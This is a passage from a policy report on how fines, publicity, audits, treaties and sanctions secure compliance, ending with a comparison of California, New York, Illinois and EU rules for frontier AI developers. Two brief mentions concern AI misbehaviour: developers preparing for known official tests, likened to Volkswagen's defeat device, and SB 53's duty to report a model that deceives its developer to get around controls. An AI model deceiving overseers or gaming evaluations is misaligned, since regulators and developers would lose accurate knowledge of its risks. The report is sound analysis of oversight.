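A fine may also work because people hear about it. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, began issuing a press release whenever a penalty passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Companies just above the cutoff paid almost the same as companies just below it, but were much more likely to appear in a release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared the two groups to separate the effect of the publicity from that of the fine.

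Johnson looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector. Within five kilometres, a press release reduced the violations found per inspection by about 1.7 from an average of 2.3, a fall of 73% with a wide margin of error. Within 50 kilometres, the fall was still about 30%. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement as from one release, because an inspection mainly affects the workplace that receives it. Other studies find that a typical OSHA inspection cuts later violations at that workplace by 48%, according to the American Economic Association's research summary *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

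Johnson found that violations of other safety standards fell by the same number as violations involving the hazards named in the release. A release prevented about 1.8 violations per inspection within ten kilometres where unions were common, but none where they were rare. Johnson concludes that employers were mainly trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers, who can use bad publicity as an argument and gain bargaining power from unions.

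Every one of these releases announced a large fine, so the study shows how much publicity adds to a penalty but not whether publicity would work without one.

### A test that the cars could recognise

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows that a company can pass every official check and still break the rule. A carmaker needs a certificate for each model before selling it in the United States, and in the 2000s regulators based that certificate on a laboratory test with a published sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen gave its diesel cars software that detected the test and switched on the full pollution controls only during it.

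Outsiders found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Engineers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments into two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them in ordinary traffic. Their results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen told regulators for more than a year that the cause was technical, and offered a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after the US Environmental Protection Agency and its Californian counterpart had made clear they would not certify the 2016 diesel models.

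The law had long allowed a fine of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the agency's first notice. That threat did not deter Volkswagen, presumably because its managers thought nobody would find out. The eventual sanctions were on a similar scale. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back cars, compensate owners and fund cleaner transport. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and accepted another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. American courts also sent two of its employees to prison. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018, although Europe had many times more of the affected cars than the United States.

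### Signing in person

When a company pays a fine, its shareholders bear most of the cost, and the manager who approved the false statement may bear none. The US Congress addressed this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer of a listed company to sign its annual and quarterly reports. An officer who signs a report knowing that it does not meet the legal requirements risks up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum for a wilful false certification is twenty years and $5 million.

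The first big prosecution showed how much a conviction depends on proving what the signatory knew. Several former finance chiefs of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Requiring executives to sign therefore works best when they must also make inquiries, so that they cannot escape liability by staying ignorant. The act partly does this by making signatories state that they have evaluated the company's internal controls.

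It is hard to tell how much the act improved the honesty of company accounts, because it covered almost every listed company and changed many rules at once. The act also created a body that licenses, investigates and fines the auditors of listed companies, but companies still pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator had argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly, and that Congress did not adopt the idea.

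### Europe's digital rules

The European Union has tried large fines on some of the world's richest companies. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, writes that splitting enforcement among 27 national authorities slowed it down. In cross-border cases, the authority of the country where a company has its main European office takes the lead. For many American technology companies, that country is Ireland.

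One of Ireland's cases was about disclosure. In December 2018, the Irish authority began investigating whether WhatsApp had told people clearly enough what it did with their data. It proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, but its counterparts in other countries objected and their joint board told it to reconsider. In September 2021, nearly three years after the investigation began, it fined WhatsApp €225 million.

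In the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, the EU made its executive body, the European Commission, the supervisor of the largest platforms and raised the maximum fine to 6% of turnover. Those platforms had to comply from August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, that December and fined it €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the act. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts X had verified, that its public ad archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers seeking access to public data.

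Central enforcement was faster than the WhatsApp case, but it still took two years to reach a decision about features that anyone with an account could see. The US government reacted within hours, with Secretary of State Marco Rubio calling the fine an attack on the American people. Later that month, the US trade representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions, and the State Department imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the act, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. A regulator deciding on the next fine has to consider the possible cost to European exporters as well as the cost to the platform.

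Christoph argues that the Commission's early investigations had an effect even before anyone paid a fine, because platforms that might have treated the act as a formality took it more seriously once they received requests for information. This is plausible and fits what happened among the paper mills, but nobody has measured the effect of the investigations as Shimshack and Ward measured the effect of fines.

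### Persuasion, escalation and legitimacy

Two older theories of regulation hold that regulators should keep penalties in reserve. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator should begin with persuasion, become harsher only if the company does not cooperate, and ease off once it does. They drew the options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, then warning letters, civil penalties, criminal charges, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, loss of the licence. Most cases should end near the base, but Ayres and Braithwaite thought this would happen only if companies believed that the regulator could and would go to the top.

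The psychologist Tom Tyler argued that penalties matter less than whether people see the law as legitimate. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who considered the law and the authorities legitimate said they broke the law less often, and their view of legitimacy predicted their answers better than their estimate of the chance of being caught did. That view depended largely on whether the police and courts had treated them fairly.

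Volkswagen's case fits the pyramid well. The company made excuses through more than a year of talks, then confessed when regulators threatened to keep its new cars off the market. The case also shows a drawback of starting gently with a company that is lying on purpose, since the cars stayed on the road in the meantime. The evidence from paper mills is harder to reconcile with the pyramid. If warnings work because they might lead to something worse, formal notices should have reduced violations at least a little, but Shimshack and Ward detected no reduction. A defender of the pyramid can reply that with only 24 fines in nine years, few mills had reason to think a notice would lead to a penalty. The Gujarat regulator had graded measures, from letters to cutting off the power, but it chose among them largely by the size of the violation, so the experiments there provide little evidence about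 rewarding cooperation.

Tyler's view does not easily explain the behavior of the Gujarat auditors. The same firms, with the same opinion of the law, wrote more honest reports for one client than for another because the terms of payment differed. But fines alone cannot explain why the paper mills complied as well as they did. The 24 fines averaged about $2,700 per violation across all 423 violations, which is very little for an industrial plant, yet only about 2% of mills were in violation in an average month. Respect for the law may be part of the reason, but so may fear of bad publicity, the wish to stay on good terms with the regulator, or the fact that a treatment system costs little to run once a mill has built it. None of the studies measured what managers thought of the rules.

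Regulators also tend to have the least legitimacy in the cases where they would need it most. Tyler's respondents were judging their own police and courts, while X was dealing with a foreign regulator whose law X's own government denounced as censorship. Fair procedure in Brussels was unlikely to change that.

### Which lessons carry over to AI developers

The lesson about paying auditors applies most directly to AI. Under the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies hire their own auditors, the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. A central fund could pay the auditors instead, and a regulator could assign them. Assigning them at random each year would be harder because few evaluators are qualified and each would need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know the client takes a lot of work.

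A second auditor can check the first by repeating a measurement if two competent people would get the same result. Training compute can be checked this way if both auditors can see the same records. But whether a developer has assessed a risk adequately is a matter of judgement, so a second auditor's disagreement would not prove that the first had lied.

The Volkswagen case applies only partly to AI. The engineers in West Virginia didn't need permission to test a car, and outsiders can likewise test a released model, although a developer that knows the official tests can prepare for them, as Volkswagen did. But outsiders can't test an unreleased model or measure a training run inside a company's data centre without the company's permission.

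The fines on paper mills were tiny by the standards of frontier developers, so the two-thirds reduction doesn't show how a $48,000 fine would affect a company worth hundreds of billions. A company's size may affect how it responds to enforcement. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005), a study of air pollution at 116 American pulp and paper mills, found that plants belonging to larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. The effect of one company's fine on others is more likely to carry over, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and each will hear of a fine on another. But a developer with friends in government may conclude that its own case would go differently, which a paper mill had less reason to think.

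Publicity changes a company's behavior only if somebody can act on it. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but they are scarce and can easily find work with a competitor, which may give them power over an employer similar to a union's. Johnson's results give no reason to expect much from publicity where neither staff nor customers are willing to use such power.

All of these studies measure success as an average over many plants and many small breaches. A river is much cleaner if violations fall by two-thirds, and it matters little which mills commit the rest. Rules for frontier developers are meant partly to prevent a single disaster at one of a few companies, and for that a regulator would need nearly complete compliance. Only the permit market in Gujarat came close to achieving this among plants that had been breaking the rules.

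## Do states keep agreements because they fear sanctions?

States that sign a treaty have no government above them to enforce it, whereas a regulator that fines a paper mill is backed by courts and police. When one state breaks the treaty, the others must decide whether to punish it, and an embargo or a war harms them too. Governments nevertheless seem to keep most of their agreements most of the time, and scholars have disagreed since the early 1990s about why. A "management" school holds that states generally mean to comply, and need help and persuasion more than punishment. An "enforcement" school replies that states mostly sign treaties they would have kept anyway, and that more demanding treaties need penalties.

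### Breaches without bad intent

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) is the main text of the management school. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how often states comply. Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no statistical way to weigh one record against the other. They therefore adopt the working assumption that states generally tend to comply, and give reasons for it. Officials are short of time, so they follow an existing rule rather than reconsider whether it is worth following. Governments negotiate treaties for years, so the result usually suits them reasonably well. Governments also feel bound by law, and other states resent an act far more when it breaks a promise.

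On this view, states seldom break treaties on purpose. Often the text is unclear. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres inland and arguably still complied. Other states lack the means to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the gases it controls, mainly because developing countries lacked the expertise. Some treaties also require changes to whole industries, which take years.

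Chayes and Chayes add that a treaty can survive a good deal of non-compliance, much as American police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. They recommend technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and more openness. They also think the other parties should keep asking a suspected violator to explain itself until it has no excuses left. They would reserve sanctions for the worst cases, because sanctions are costly, hard to organise and may not work. Their 1995 book, *The New Sovereignty*, develops the argument that states now depend on so many international bodies that few can do without their good standing.

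Their best example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. American satellites spotted it in 1983. The Soviet government insisted that it tracked spacecraft, but admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to remove it. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute, but made progress on future arms agreements depend on the radar's removal, so the Soviet Union had something to lose by keeping it. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) regards this patience as a mistake. It argues that Washington avoids confronting violations to protect the negotiating process, and honours agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

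### Treaties that require little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high and that states rarely punish each other, but deny that this makes punishment unnecessary. In their analogy, a school board member who supported cuts to music budgets finds that her district's orchestras play no more wrong notes at concerts than those in a district that kept its rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may comply so often because they avoid treaties they would be tempted to break.

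A treaty's "depth" is the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues use a model to show why deeper treaties need heavier penalties. Suppose two countries agree to cut their tariffs. Let T be what one of them gains by cheating for one period, B the benefit it gets from the treaty in each period, and δ the value it puts on a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now. If the other country responds by suspending the treaty for n periods, cheating does not pay as long as

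T ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

With δ at 0.95, the cheat loses 1.85 times B from a two-period suspension and 19 times B from a permanent one. As the agreed cuts get larger, T grows faster than B, so the suspension has to last longer to deter cheating. In their example, where both countries start with tariffs of 100%, two periods are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%. Even permanent suspension cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

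Governments could agree on harsher penalties, but a recession or a powerful lobby may one day make breaking a trade agreement worth more to their leaders than free trade. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders therefore choose penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they most need to.

### Evidence that would separate the two schools

Downs and colleagues find few treaties that demand large changes without penalties, though there should be many if penalties don't matter. The second US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, SALT II, let both sides increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%, roughly what they had planned. Later agreements made real cuts, but the Soviet system was changing or collapsing at the time, so it is hard to know how much the treaties contributed.

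The enforcement school also predicts that penalties will grow as rules tighten, and in trade they did. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a case could block the ruling, and the members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where retaliation goes ahead unless every member opposes it. This supports the enforcement school, but trade is only one policy area, and negotiators chose the commitments and the penalties together.

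Another test is why states have actually broken agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers each came to nearly 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% over its announced size. Both navies were able to calculate their ships' tonnage. Under GATT, governments mostly broke the rules to protect industries with political influence, and few claimed to have misunderstood them. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution set clear targets whose meaning nobody disputed. Its members had enough time to meet them, and those with more political capacity complied no better than the rest.

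Both schools cite the treaties on oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, with little success, because nobody could watch the captains. In 1978 they required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance rose to almost 100%. Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that inspectors could easily check. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day. The easier check and the heavier penalty arrived together, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

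Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. But governments know much less about how to bring about such changes than how to impose penalties.

### From an inspector's report to a UN sanction

Nuclear non-proliferation is a harder test, because some governments badly want nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In these checks, called safeguards, inspectors compare a state's declarations with their own measurements. They report problems to the agency's director general, who informs a board of 35 governments.

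The board decides whether the state is in non-compliance and reports it to the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions binding on every UN member if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) vetoes the decision. The agency itself can only withdraw technical help and suspend a state's membership. A technical finding therefore leads to serious penalties only after political votes in both the board and the Council.

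### Iraq before and after 1991

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites about twice a year and reported nothing wrong. Iraq was also working on undeclared uranium enrichment, with equipment from suppliers in the United States, West Germany and elsewhere. It faced no sanctions for this because the inspectors had not found it. The UN embargo of August 1990 was a response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

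After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and kept the embargo until Iraq disarmed. The inspectors found the enrichment equipment within months, and the IAEA board declared Iraq non-compliant that July, about ten years after the secret work began. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). It had suspended all its banned programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once the sanctions ended.

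Military defeat, inspections and an embargo that badly hurt ordinary Iraqis together rid Iraq of its weapons of mass destruction. But Iraq kept obstructing the inspectors, so American officials assumed it was still hiding some. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none.

### North Korea from 1993 to 2006

North Korea accepted inspections in 1992. Chayes and Chayes, writing soon afterwards, cited this as a success for diplomatic and economic pressure. The IAEA's chemists then found that North Korea had separated plutonium, a bomb material, more often than it had declared. American satellite pictures also pointed to two hidden waste sites. The agency asked to inspect them in February 1993, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

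The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found North Korea non-compliant with its safeguards agreement on 1 April 1993. Six weeks later the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but imposed no penalty. In 1994 the United States began preparing sanctions and considered an air strike, while also negotiating. That October North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production under inspection, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

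The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the NPT in January 2003. The board reported the country to the Council again in February, but the Council took no action for more than three years. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later, thirteen and a half years after the board's first finding. The sanctions did not prevent five more tests by 2017.

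The management school can point out that a bargain with North Korea achieved more than any sanction. But North Korea made that bargain under threat and apparently cheated on it, and it could then build a bomb in less time than the UN Security Council needed to agree on a penalty.

### Iran up to December 2026

An exile group revealed Iran's undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors confirmed it the following year. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions that December when it refused. Iran still went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000 by 2013. From 2012, American and European measures against its oil and banks did far more economic damage than the Council's sanctions had. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and closer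 inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

The deal's drafters wanted to stop a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If one party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China deny that they are valid. Kossaify (2026) reports in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that the UN committee responsible for the sanctions was paralysed a year later. The procedure avoided a veto, but it could not make unwilling governments carry out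 the sanctions.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran non-compliant because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined the war on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with it. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, according to an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). A second war began in February 2026.

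The IAEA board needed another resolution to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the 2025 breach, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The board passed it on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with Russia and China opposed. Since either country can veto new sanctions, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

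Before June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iranian sites almost daily. In November 2026 it still could not say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that Iran, Russia and China told the agency's board that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended. In a letter of 2 December, Iran added that the UN resolution behind the 2015 nuclear deal had expired and that nothing under it had legal effect, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants, but it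 left the outside world knowing much less about Iran's uranium.

### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus; the US government put the number at more than 1,400. UN investigators were already in the city to look into earlier reports of chemical attacks. Within four weeks they confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes.

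Russia, Syria's main protector, then worked out a plan with the United States. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014, ten months after the attack. This was among the fastest disarmaments on record, and it followed both a believable threat of force and Russia's agreement to the terms.

Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme, and its forces later used chlorine and sarin. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions. A sarin attack that April killed more than 80 people, and the United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days later. After a joint UN investigation blamed the Syrian government in October, Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. The convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. None of this ended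 the programme, and inspectors gained much wider access only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

### Trade bans and payments in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy the ozone layer. Its members may not trade these gases with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stays out loses a market. Since 1990 rich members have also paid poorer members' extra costs of complying.

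Downs and colleagues called the Montreal Protocol a shallow treaty, because most of the early cuts came before governments had ratified it and companies were ready to make them anyway. Scott Barrett, one of the economists they relied on, later argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions were essential to getting countries to join and stay. The treaty has also become much deeper. Its original target was to halve CFC use, but within three years members had agreed to end CFC use entirely. Every state has since joined.

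Members of the Montreal Protocol have responded to breaches with both help and pressure. Russia said in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. Other members restricted its exports and helped pay to close its factories, and production stopped about five years later. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back.

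The CFC-11 case supports the management school because no treaty body punished China. But China's government had little reason to defend small illegal factories, and cheap substitutes existed, whereas Iran and North Korea were protecting programmes their own leaders had ordered.

### How often economic sanctions work

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott compiled the best-known record of sanctions outcomes in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. The 1990 edition covers 115 cases and counts 40, or 34%, as successes. The researchers scored each case from 1 to 4 for its result and from 1 to 4 for the sanctions' contribution, and counted it as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more. The 2007 edition covers 204 episodes and again finds success in 34%. The rate was about half where the aim was a modest change of policy, and about a fifth where it was to stop a military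 adventure.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes counted by Hufbauer and colleagues and accepted only five, or about 4% of all the cases they had studied. He concluded that force had settled 18 of the others, that the target had never conceded in eight, that six were not economic sanctions, and that three were unclear. Much of the gap arises because Pape asked whether sanctions could achieve a major political goal without force, while Hufbauer and colleagues also gave them credit for contributing to a result alongside force or other measures. Elliott defended that choice in a reply. The higher success rate from Hufbauer and colleagues is more relevant to a government that can combine sanctions with other pressure, though it depends on the researchers' judgement about how much the sanctions contributed.

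Both counts may miss the most effective threats. Suppose governments threaten 100 countries with sanctions. Forty concede at once, and 12 of the other 60 concede after suffering sanctions. Anyone who studies only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 20%, although 52 of the 100 countries conceded. Hufbauer and colleagues include some threats, but a threat that works quietly is easy to overlook. Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) tested this idea on American cases and found strong support for it.

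Chayes and Chayes themselves give examples of outside pressure working. Japan accepted a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions, and American pressure in the 1970s persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to give up plants that could have produced plutonium. All three relied heavily on American markets or protection. North Korea did not, so these cases are weak evidence of how it would respond to a threat.

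### When inspections expose too much

States also refuse inspections for reasons unrelated to cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret, and another wants proof that it has not. Inspections must be intrusive enough to make cheating likely to be caught, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own forces. For example, if deterring cheating took an 80% chance of detection, but any access giving more than a 60% chance also showed the inspecting state where to strike, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

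In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a state was complying, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the other state could respond to a breach as quickly as it would have without a treaty, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons, but that office also protected his life. The United States was supporting plots against him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The evidence for Iraq's fears is strong, but the conclusion about the war is less certain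 because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, whatever the inspectors found.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which foreign spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could limit missile silos because the silos were visible from satellites. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors on the ground. Negotiators gave up on "anytime, anywhere" access and agreed instead to a sensor at the factory gate that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

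A neutral inspectorate could also solve the problem if it told other states only whether the inspected state had complied. The inspected state would have to trust it to reveal nothing else, and Iran says it does not trust the IAEA. American attacks have twice followed the agency's findings, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. In November 2026 the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran replied that the reward might tempt inspectors to spy, and the agency's director general promised in a letter that inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

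## What penalties do today's laws place behind AI disclosures and audits?

A government can fine a company in its territory without needing a vote by other governments. Four laws now allow such fines on frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act. The state laws cap fines at $1 million to $3 million per violation. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which for the largest developers is hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

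| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models; stricter duties above 10^25 operations |
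| Disclosures | Safety framework; report on each new model; incidents within 15 days | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; registration | Same as New York | Technical documentation, risk assessments and serious incidents, mostly to the regulator |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly | None on a fixed schedule; the Commission may evaluate a model |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; financial regulator for registration | Attorney General; emergency agency for registration | European Commission |
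| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum as a share of $500 million | 0.2% | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.2%, then 0.6% | About 3% |

### Promises that a company writes for itself

California's law came first, and the other two states copied most of it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

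A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on ten topics, including how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally.

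The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send one of these documents, report a serious incident, or follow its own framework. The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. But the act does not require any particular level of safety. Developers only have to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to a legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

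Suppose Northlight, the invented developer from the first section, promises in its framework that before every release, an outside party will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. If Northlight skips the test to meet a deadline, it breaks the law even if the model is harmless. If it had promised only that a manager would consider testing, it would have complied even if the manager decided against testing and the model was dangerous. Northlight can also weaken its promise at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

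A penalty for breaking promises gives a company a reason to promise less. But the leading developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, and the act makes those commitments binding. A company that weakens its framework must also do so publicly, which may hurt it if its customers or staff care.

Under the rule on false statements, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that the company knew a statement was false. Proving such knowledge was the difficulty in the HealthSouth prosecution. The company avoids liability only if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

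The duty to report incidents is narrower. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. The developer also has to report, even if no harm results, when a model deceives it to get around its controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

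Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents, publish basic facts about each model and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, only large frontier developers can be fined for these breaches. A start-up with $400 million in revenue would break these laws if it concealed a fatal incident, but it could not be fined under them.

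### New York's register and Illinois's auditors

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the rules on frameworks and model reports in California's SB 53 almost word for word. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that, unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can add reporting requirements by regulation.

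New York also prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names its owners and contacts. This resembles a licence, but the fine for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The public list of companies that have filed may be more useful than the fine, because outsiders will see which companies are missing. New York and Illinois both charge developers the cost of running their schemes, which should help the regulators keep checking companies that have so far complied.

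Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the rules on frameworks, model reports and honest statements, and must have access to unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit's stated scope does not include incident reporting, which is in a separate part of the act.

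As in Gujarat, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars the company from tying payment to the result. This removes the most direct pressure, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. Nobody rechecks a sample of the auditor's findings, and the act has no fine for an auditor who signs a false report. Regulators may also not see the full report, because the company can redact trade secrets and security details from their copy.

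A developer that fails to have the audit done risks a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The same caps apply to breaking its framework, but skipping the audit could still be cheaper than paying for the breaches it would reveal. If an audit exposed five breaches and a court counted each as a separate violation, the fines could reach $1 million plus four times $3 million, or $13 million. The developer would save up to $12 million in fines by skipping the audit in the first year, unless the attorney general learned of the breaches another way.

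### How the state penalties shrank

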